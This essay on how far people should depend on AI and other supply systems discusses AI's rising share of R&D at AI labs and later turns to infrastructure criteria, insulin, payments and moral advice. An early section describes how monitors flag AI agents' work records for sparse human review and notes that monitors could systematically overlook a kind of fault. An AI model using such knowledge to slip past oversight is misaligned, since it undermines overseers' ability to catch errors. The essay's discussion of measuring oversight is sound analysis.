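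AI companies are the best place to look for evidence, because their staff use AI to build its successors. Before February 2025, Claude wrote a few per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its software. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80 per cent, and Infobae reported in October that the share for September was above 90 per cent, according to a securities filing. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

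The share of code written by AI shows little about who is in charge. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is more useful because it also covers how people oversee AI agents. According to a Chinese news report on these figures, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company listed about 15,000 research and development tasks and graded each type of task by how much of it AI did. In August 2026, Claude led about 26 per cent of the work under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It was at least a collaborator on more than 90 per cent of the work, and fully autonomous on none. Claude models did the grading, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

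The figures on oversight can support either side. IT之家 reports that automatic monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and that people examine the 50 or so with the highest priority, about one in 2,000. If the monitors rank the records well, 50 may be enough. If they tend to overlook a certain kind of fault, the people checking will rarely see it.

Anthropic's staff still choose most of the goals and judge the results, but some feel they are losing track. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". An automated reviewer reads every proposed change to the company's code, and the company estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. People had missed those bugs, so the reviewer adds protection, but it would have missed the other two-thirds.

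METR, an outside group that studies the abilities of AI systems, tried to measure AI's effect on progress in an 11-week examination of Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Different analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, so readers can't easily check the estimate.

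Google DeepMind's account seems closer to continuity with earlier tools. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code by October, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company had seen no significant acceleration in its own progress. In November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International.

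These figures fit Narayanan's view so far, since people still direct the work at both companies, but they don't show that it will hold. The share of work that Claude leads at Anthropic rose by about 25 percentage points in six months, and at that rate it would reach 100 per cent in another year and a half. Few trends continue at a steady rate for that long, but for Narayanan's view to hold, human direction would have to prove much harder to replace than the work Claude has already taken over.

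### Explaining a proof on video

The programme committee of STOC, one of the leading conferences in theoretical computer science, says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. To keep people's understanding from falling behind, the conference adopted experimental rules for 2027 that require a video of an author explaining each paper. The rules also limit each person to five submissions, which are public and carry their authors' names. Authors and reviewers may still use AI.

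The rule separates understanding a result from producing it. A mathematician can let AI find a proof, have a computer check every step, and be confident that the theorem is true without knowing why. Requiring an explanation gives her a reason to learn how the proof works, knowledge she may need to extend or teach it, but doesn't preserve her ability to find proofs unaided.

A video is fairly weak evidence of understanding, however. An author could read out an AI-written explanation, and viewers can't ask questions. A short live interview would be harder to fake but also harder to organise. The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice the number for each of the previous two years, and interviewing for ten minutes per submission would take almost 280 hours. The rule will still do some good if authors find gaps in their understanding while preparing to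 record.

### What would count as evidence

A further rise in the share of code written by AI would not help settle the dispute, because both sides expect one. Narayanan predicts that even handing over every task in most office jobs would cause no sudden break. Rapid economic growth would not settle it either, since Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence in a booming economy. The two sides expect different results from other measurements, and Chan and colleagues or Kulveit and colleagues have proposed versions of several of these.

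| What to measure | Would favour continuity | Would favour a break |
|---|---|---|
| Errors planted in AI-written work | Reviewers go on finding about the same share | Reviewers find fewer each year, though the errors are no harder |
| How researchers spend their time | They move from writing code to choosing questions and checking answers | They do less checking too, and companies employ fewer of them |
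| Repairs without the usual AI model | A team can do them, more slowly | Nobody can do them |
| Major company decisions | People regularly change or reject AI's proposals for good reasons | People approve nearly everything, or have no say |
| Government where AI has replaced much paid work | Officials respond to voters as much as before | Officials respond less, even though elections continue |

None of these measures is decisive alone. Reviewers might reject few proposals because the proposals are good, so a better test is to plant errors and see whether reviewers catch them. Workers' share of national income could fall because of weaker unions or higher rents, so researchers would need to compare industries and countries where AI replaced people at different times.

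Each side could also explain away evidence against its view. Someone who believes in continuity can say that institutions need longer to adapt, and someone who expects disempowerment can say that it has not happened yet. Both would be more convincing if they named a date and a result that would change their minds. For instance, if reviewers found 80 of 100 planted errors in 2027 but only 50 of 100 equally difficult ones in 2030, it would be hard to maintain that people had simply moved on to supervising.

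That comparison needs a first measurement taken while companies still employ people who remember doing the work themselves. One Anthropic employee had already gone about five months without writing any code.

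## How to judge a particular dependence

Planting errors for reviewers to find might show by 2030 whether they have kept their skill, but a company has to decide now whether its engineers should keep writing some code by hand. Governments and regulators make similar decisions about electricity, banking and metals before they have all the evidence, and they have published the criteria they use.

### Which organisations a country can't do without

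Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2557 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, each member state must identify the organisations whose failure would seriously disrupt essential services such as power, drinking water and health care. To judge how serious a disruption would be, governments must consider:

- how many people use the service;
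- how far other sectors depend on it;
- how badly, and for how long, an incident could affect the economy, society, the environment, public safety or health;
- the organisation's market share;
- the area affected, with attention to isolated places such as islands and mountains;
- how important the organisation is to keeping up the service, given the alternatives.

The directive has no formula for combining these, and governments may set their own thresholds. The European Commission gives non-binding advice in *Commission Guidelines and reporting template* (2025). It notes that a service with few users can still matter a great deal if they are vulnerable, rely on it heavily or can't wait. It also advises governments to judge an alternative by how easily people can get it, how quickly they can switch, how good it is and how much extra it costs. An island's only ferry company, with 3,000 customers,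 could therefore count for more than a bus company with 300,000 customers in a city that has five others.

The test identifies providers, so it would not detect a skill that everyone had forgotten. Among food businesses, it covers only large manufacturers, wholesalers and distributors, which excludes a village's only shop. Governments had until 17 July 2026 to draw up their lists. Ten months before that deadline, most had not implemented the directive, according to Agence Europe's *Critical infrastructures; Commission publishes guidelines to help Member States implement 2022 directive*.

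### How long a bank can be out of action

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, focuses on how long a service can be down. It requires each firm to set an "impact tolerance" for every important service. This is the most disruption the firm considers tolerable, and it must include a length of time, such as 24 hours. A bank can work it out by imagining the service down for one day, then two, and so on, until a longer outage would endanger the bank or the financial system. If the danger begins after five days, the tolerance must be five days or less.

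Firms must assume that a disruption will happen and ignore its cause and likelihood. This stops managers from dismissing an outage as too improbable to plan for. But the tolerance applies to each disruption separately. A bank with a 24-hour tolerance could stay within it even if its service were down for 23 hours every week, or about 14 per cent of the time. Other rules and customer complaints would presumably put a stop to that.

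A tolerance also depends on whose harm counts. The Prudential Regulation Authority is mainly concerned with whether firms and the financial system survive. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Building operational resilience* sets the limit at the first point where a disruption would cause "intolerable levels of harm" to consumers or put the market's integrity at risk. It doesn't define intolerable harm, because this varies between firms, but describes it as harm from which consumers can't easily recover. The law firm Browne Jacobson's *Three peaks of consumer protection* sets out the factors. A day's delay to a rent payment might only inconvenience one customer but start the eviction of another.

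### Which raw materials Europe might run short of

The European Commission gives each raw material two scores. Under the European Union's Critical Raw Materials Act of 2024, a material is critical if it scores at least 2.8 for economic importance and at least 1 for supply risk. Blengini, Nuss and colleagues (2017), in *EU methodology for critical raw materials assessment*, explained the calculation. Economic importance is

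EI = (sum of A × Q over all industries) × S₁

For each industry, A is the share of the material that goes there and Q is the value the industry adds to the economy. S₁ lowers the score if industry has good substitutes. Supply risk is

SR = [G × I/2 + E × (1 − I/2)] × (1 − R) × S₂

G measures how concentrated world supply is in a few countries, especially badly governed ones, and E does the same for the EU's own sources. I is the share of its consumption that the EU imports, R is the share of supply that comes from recycling old products, and S₂ is another allowance for substitutes.

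Blengini and colleagues used tungsten to show how concentration affects supply risk. In 2010 China produced 85 per cent of the world's supply. They squared 85 to get 7,225, then multiplied by 6.18 for the quality of China's government and 1.1 for its export tax, which gives about 49,100. The other nine countries together added less than 200. Dividing the total by 10,000 gives 4.9 for G. If E were 2.5 and the EU imported all its tungsten, the average of G and E would be 3.7. If recycling also provided a fifth of supply and substitutes reduced the risk by a further 10 per cent, supply risk would be about 2.7, far above the threshold.

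The supply risk score does not depend on how long stocks would last, so a metal with a two-year stockpile can score the same as one with a two-week stockpile. The economic importance score is also a rough guide to harm. A metal used only in car badges would be credited with the value of the whole car industry, less the reduction for substitutes. Blengini and colleagues describe the method as a screening tool and a "snapshot in time" that counts only substitutes already available. *Raw material "criticality"*, by Frenzel, Kullik and colleagues, is much harsher about such assessments in general. It calls them "fundamentally flawed" because they ignore standard risk theory, and says many of the materials on these lists are probably not critical.

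### Six questions

All these official tests are about protecting a supply. To judge a dependence as a whole, people also need to ask what they have lost while the supply was working. A reasonable order is:

1. How likely is an interruption?
2. How soon would harm begin, and how long would restoration take?
3. Would the substitutes fail at the same time?
4. Who can cut off the supply?
5. Is the lost capacity valuable in itself?
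6. What would a fallback cost, and who would pay?

Past failures are the best guide to how likely an interruption is. Where there is no useful record, it is safer to assume that an interruption will happen, as British banks must. An unlikely interruption can be ignored only if it would also do little harm.

How long the backup lasts often matters more than how long the outage lasts. Suppose a storm cuts off a hospital's electricity for three days. Nobody comes to harm if its generators have fuel for a week, but if they have fuel for only six hours, patients on ventilators face 66 hours without power, and some will die. Doubling the six-hour supply would still leave them 60 hours short, so it might not save anyone in this storm, but it could be an excellent investment if most power cuts last less than 12 hours.

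The amount in stock can also be misleading. A clinic that receives a week's supply of a drug every Monday has only a day's worth left on Sunday. If deliveries stop for three days, starting at a random time, there is a three in seven chance that the clinic misses its Monday delivery and runs out, even though it orders a week's supply at a time.

To find out whether substitutes would fail together, people can list what each one needs, such as electricity, a phone signal, an open road or a particular company. They should then list everyone who could deliberately cut off the supply, and what would stop them. Pettit would count such power as domination even if nobody used it. It also matters in practice because an opponent may wait until stocks are very low, whereas the timing of a storm doesn't depend on stock levels.

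The value of a lost capacity is worth considering even if the supply is perfectly safe. Shelby's tiers for banks leave out this kind of loss because they classify services by importance and fallback. The cost of a fallback comes last because it depends on how long the fallback must run and what it must survive. Who pays also matters, since the manager who saves money by cutting a fallback is often not the person who will need it.

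### Cooked food and insulin

Households lose gas or electricity fairly often, but hardly anyone loses every means of cooking for long. Healthy adults can live on bread and tinned food for days. A baby who drinks powdered formula needs boiled water within hours, so that household has more reason to keep a camping stove or some ready-made formula. In a power cut, an electric kettle fails along with an electric hob, but a stove that runs on a gas canister still works. A utility company can cut off a house's supply, but nobody controls access to fire. People have lost the ability to live on raw wild food, and few would want it back. Dependence on cooking is therefore acceptable, with a cheap precaution that most households can afford.

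Losing access to insulin is far more urgent. People with type 1 diabetes make little or none of their own, and someone whose insulin pump fails can become seriously ill within a day. Before doctors began treating patients with insulin in 1922, most people with the disease died within a year or two of diagnosis. Three companies, Novo Nordisk, Eli Lilly and Sanofi, make most of the world's supply, and changing brands can require medical advice, so a factory problem or pricing decision at one of them can affect many people.

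Unopened insulin lasts until its expiry date in a refrigerator, and most types last about four weeks at room temperature. A patient with a spare month's supply can wait out a three-day delay, and if she always uses the oldest insulin first, she pays for the spare month only once. An insurer that won't pay for a new box until the last one is nearly empty leaves her without that protection. Patients lose no abilities by taking insulin, and it lets them use the ones they have, so the dependence is worth accepting. Insurers or the state should pay for a reserve when patients can't afford one.

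### Card payments and satellite timing

Card payments fail more often than insulin supplies, but the failures usually last hours. A family with food at home can wait that long, but a driver with an empty tank on a cold night may not be able to. Changing banks doesn't always help, because banks around the world use some of the same services, such as the messaging service Swift. An outage at Swift in July 2024 affected large payments between institutions in Britain and elsewhere, according to the Bank of England's *Operational resilience in a macroprudential framework*. The Bank's *Financial Stability in Focus* notes that payments are the only service for which its Financial Policy Committee has said how quickly it expects firms to recover.

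Companies and governments can cut off cards deliberately. When Visa and Mastercard suspended operations in Russia in March 2022, their cards from Russian banks stopped working abroad but still worked in Russian shops, because Russia had built its own processing system after earlier sanctions. A domestic substitute can therefore work, though a foreign government may regret that it weakened the sanctions.

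Few people would miss the skill of counting change, though some value the privacy of cash. The difficulty is paying to keep cash available for when card payments fail. People who always use cards have little reason to support cash machines, even though they would need them in an outage, and shops bear the expense of handling cash while everyone benefits. Sweden's measures suggest that governments may need to require some shops and banks to keep handling cash.

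Satellite timing is easier to overlook, because the people who depend on it rarely know they do. When a phone mast or an electricity substation loses the signal, its own clock takes over and slowly drifts. If the equipment can tolerate an error of 1.5 millionths of a second, a clock that drifts by 0.25 millionths of a second an hour will stay within that limit for only six hours. One that drifts by 0.02 millionths an hour will stay within it for 75 hours, long enough to cover a three-day outage.

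Jamming can block all the satellite systems in an area at once, and the engineers who restore the power may need the phones that have just failed. No human skill has been lost, because nobody could ever keep time to a millionth of a second. The main question is who should buy the backup. A phone company that pays for better clocks also protects the power company and the ambulance service, so it will probably buy fewer than society needs. The case for public money or regulation is therefore stronger than it is for camping stoves. The European directive would only partly solve the problem, since it excludes the infrastructure of the EU's own space programme, including the Galileo satellites.

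### Mental arithmetic and moral decisions

A solar-powered calculator costs a few pounds, no company can switch it off, and someone who loses it can use pencil and paper, so the questions about interruption hardly matter here. The skill worth keeping is rough estimation, which helps people notice when they have mistyped a number. Arithmetic practice takes up mainly children's time. Ten minutes every school day adds up to about 32 hours a year, which they could have spent on statistics or music. Schools could reasonably spend more of that time on estimation and less on speed.

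Letting an AI make one's moral decisions is different from asking it for an objection one hadn't considered. Suppose a man asks an assistant whether to report a colleague, how to divide his time between his children and his sick father, and whether to forgive his brother, and does whatever it recommends. Most of these decisions can wait if the service fails for an afternoon, and he could switch to another assistant within minutes if it disappeared for good. His own judgement might take far longer to recover, although nobody has measured how long.

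The substitutes may not be independent, because different AI models are trained on much of the same writing, and the friends he might ask could be using the same assistant. The developer can also change the advice without asking him. If ten million people each asked the same model one moral question a day, an update that changed one answer in a thousand would alter 10,000 decisions a day, perhaps all in the same direction. Friends and relatives would also give plenty of bad advice, but their mistakes would vary.

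Moral judgement is worth protecting on every account of core capacities described earlier, but the man's decisions also affect the people around him. If he is cruel when he is angry and the assistant persuades him to be fair, his children may be better off, and it would be odd to tell them that his practice mattered more. The case for handing over moral decisions is therefore strongest when a person judges badly and knows it. Even then, the man could decide first, ask the assistant for the strongest objection, and explain his final choice to the people it affects. This takes longer and he will make some mistakes, but he keeps practising moral judgement.

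### Where the four positions agree

Few writers have discussed all six cases, so these verdicts are inferences from their principles.

| Dependence | Ordinary progress | Vulnerability | Core capacities | A way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooked food | Accept | Accept, with a spare way to cook | Accept | Accept, since people can change fuels |
| Insulin | Accept | Accept, with reserves and several makers | Accept | Accept, since patients can change makers |
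| Card payments | Accept | Keep cash working | Accept | Keep cash working |
| Satellite timing | Accept | Build a backup | Accept | Build a backup |
| Mental arithmetic | Let the skill go | Keep enough to spot errors | Keep estimation | Keep enough to spot errors |
| AI moral decisions | Accept if the benefits are large | Reject if a supplier controls the advice | Reject | Reject if the user can't tell when to stop |

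Both sides accept dependence on insulin. As with farming, people who want a dependence to have a way back can approve only if they count switching to another source as a way out, since living without insulin would mean an early death. People who value core capacities accept this bodily dependence because it leaves someone free to think, work and love.

The disagreement over card payments and satellite timing is mostly about money. Someone who sees dependence as ordinary progress could support a backup if an outage were likely or costly enough, and someone who worries about vulnerability could drop a backup that cost more than it was likely to save. Better estimates of how often these systems fail and how much a failure costs would bring the two sides closer together.

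Better estimates would do much less to settle the argument over moral decisions. Suppose the man ran the model on his own computer, where nobody else could change it, and its advice was reliably good. Most of the worry about a supplier's power would disappear. Someone who wanted the dependence to be reversible would have less to fear, though the man would still be badly placed to notice if the advice stopped suiting his life. Danaher's rule could allow the arrangement if its benefits were more than slight. Ferdman would still object, because the man would no longer be making his own decisions.

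### Hidden value judgements

Critics of checklists can point to the raw materials list, which sets separate thresholds for supply risk and economic importance. A metal that scores 5 on supply risk and 2.7 on economic importance stays off the list, while one that scores 1 and 2.8 goes on. Multiplying the scores instead would give the first metal 13.5 and the second 2.8. The choice of thresholds over multiplication affects which mines and research projects get help. The law also puts "strategic" materials on the list whatever they score, which is how copper got there despite falling short on supply risk.

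*A review of methods and data to determine raw material criticality* (Schrijvers, Hool and colleagues, 2020) traces such differences to the choice of aims, indicators, thresholds and ways of combining scores. It quotes the economist Roderick Eggert's remark that "Criticality is in the eye of the beholder". Machacek (2017) writes that little is known about how the experts who make these assessments influence the results.

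The six questions avoid some of these problems because they don't produce a total score, but they still require judgement. Whoever answers them has to decide which harms count and how much delay is acceptable. The order also reflects a point of view. Starting with interruptions suits an engineer, but Ferdman would probably start with the lost capacity and might not consider the price of a generator at all.

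People can make the judgements easier to see by writing down whose harm they counted and asking those people whether they agree. A shopper with £20 until Friday may disagree with a bank about what kind of outage is tolerable. Firms may consult too few people. A Bank of England official said she expected "greater engagement" between payment systems, their members and the wider market over impact tolerances, according to PYMNTS's *BoE Urges UK Payment Firms to Upgrade Operational Resilience*.

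It also helps to answer the questions again with different values. Someone who cares only about convenience and someone who cares only about independence would both want patients to have insulin. They would disagree about whether to rely on technology for moral decisions, and no choice of weights could turn that disagreement about values into a technical one. A government should be more cautious about imposing its verdict on that question than on access to insulin.

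### Many small dependencies

Applying a checklist to one tool at a time can miss a serious problem, even if every tool passes. Suppose a household relies on 20 services, each of which fails on one day in a thousand. If the failures are unrelated, at least one service will be down on about seven days a year, but two or more will fail on the same day only about once in 15 years. If all 20 run on one company's computers, and those fail on one day in a thousand, the household will lose everything at once about every three years. The checklist would miss this difference because each service, taken alone, is equally likely to fail in both cases.

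To catch this, the household could start with the shared cause and ask what would stop if the electricity, the phone network or a particular company were unavailable for three days. The Prudential Regulation Authority requires firms to do part of this by considering related services that share staff or equipment when they set tolerances. The raw materials method has a similar gap, because a factory may need a dozen materials and stop for lack of any one. A study for the European Parliament suggests extending the method to whole groups of products and sectors.

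Lost skills can add up in the same way, as they did for the man who handed over one everyday activity a year, but they are harder to count. Once a year he could list the decisions he still makes for himself and compare the list with the previous year's. A shorter list isn't necessarily bad, since he may be making fewer but harder decisions.
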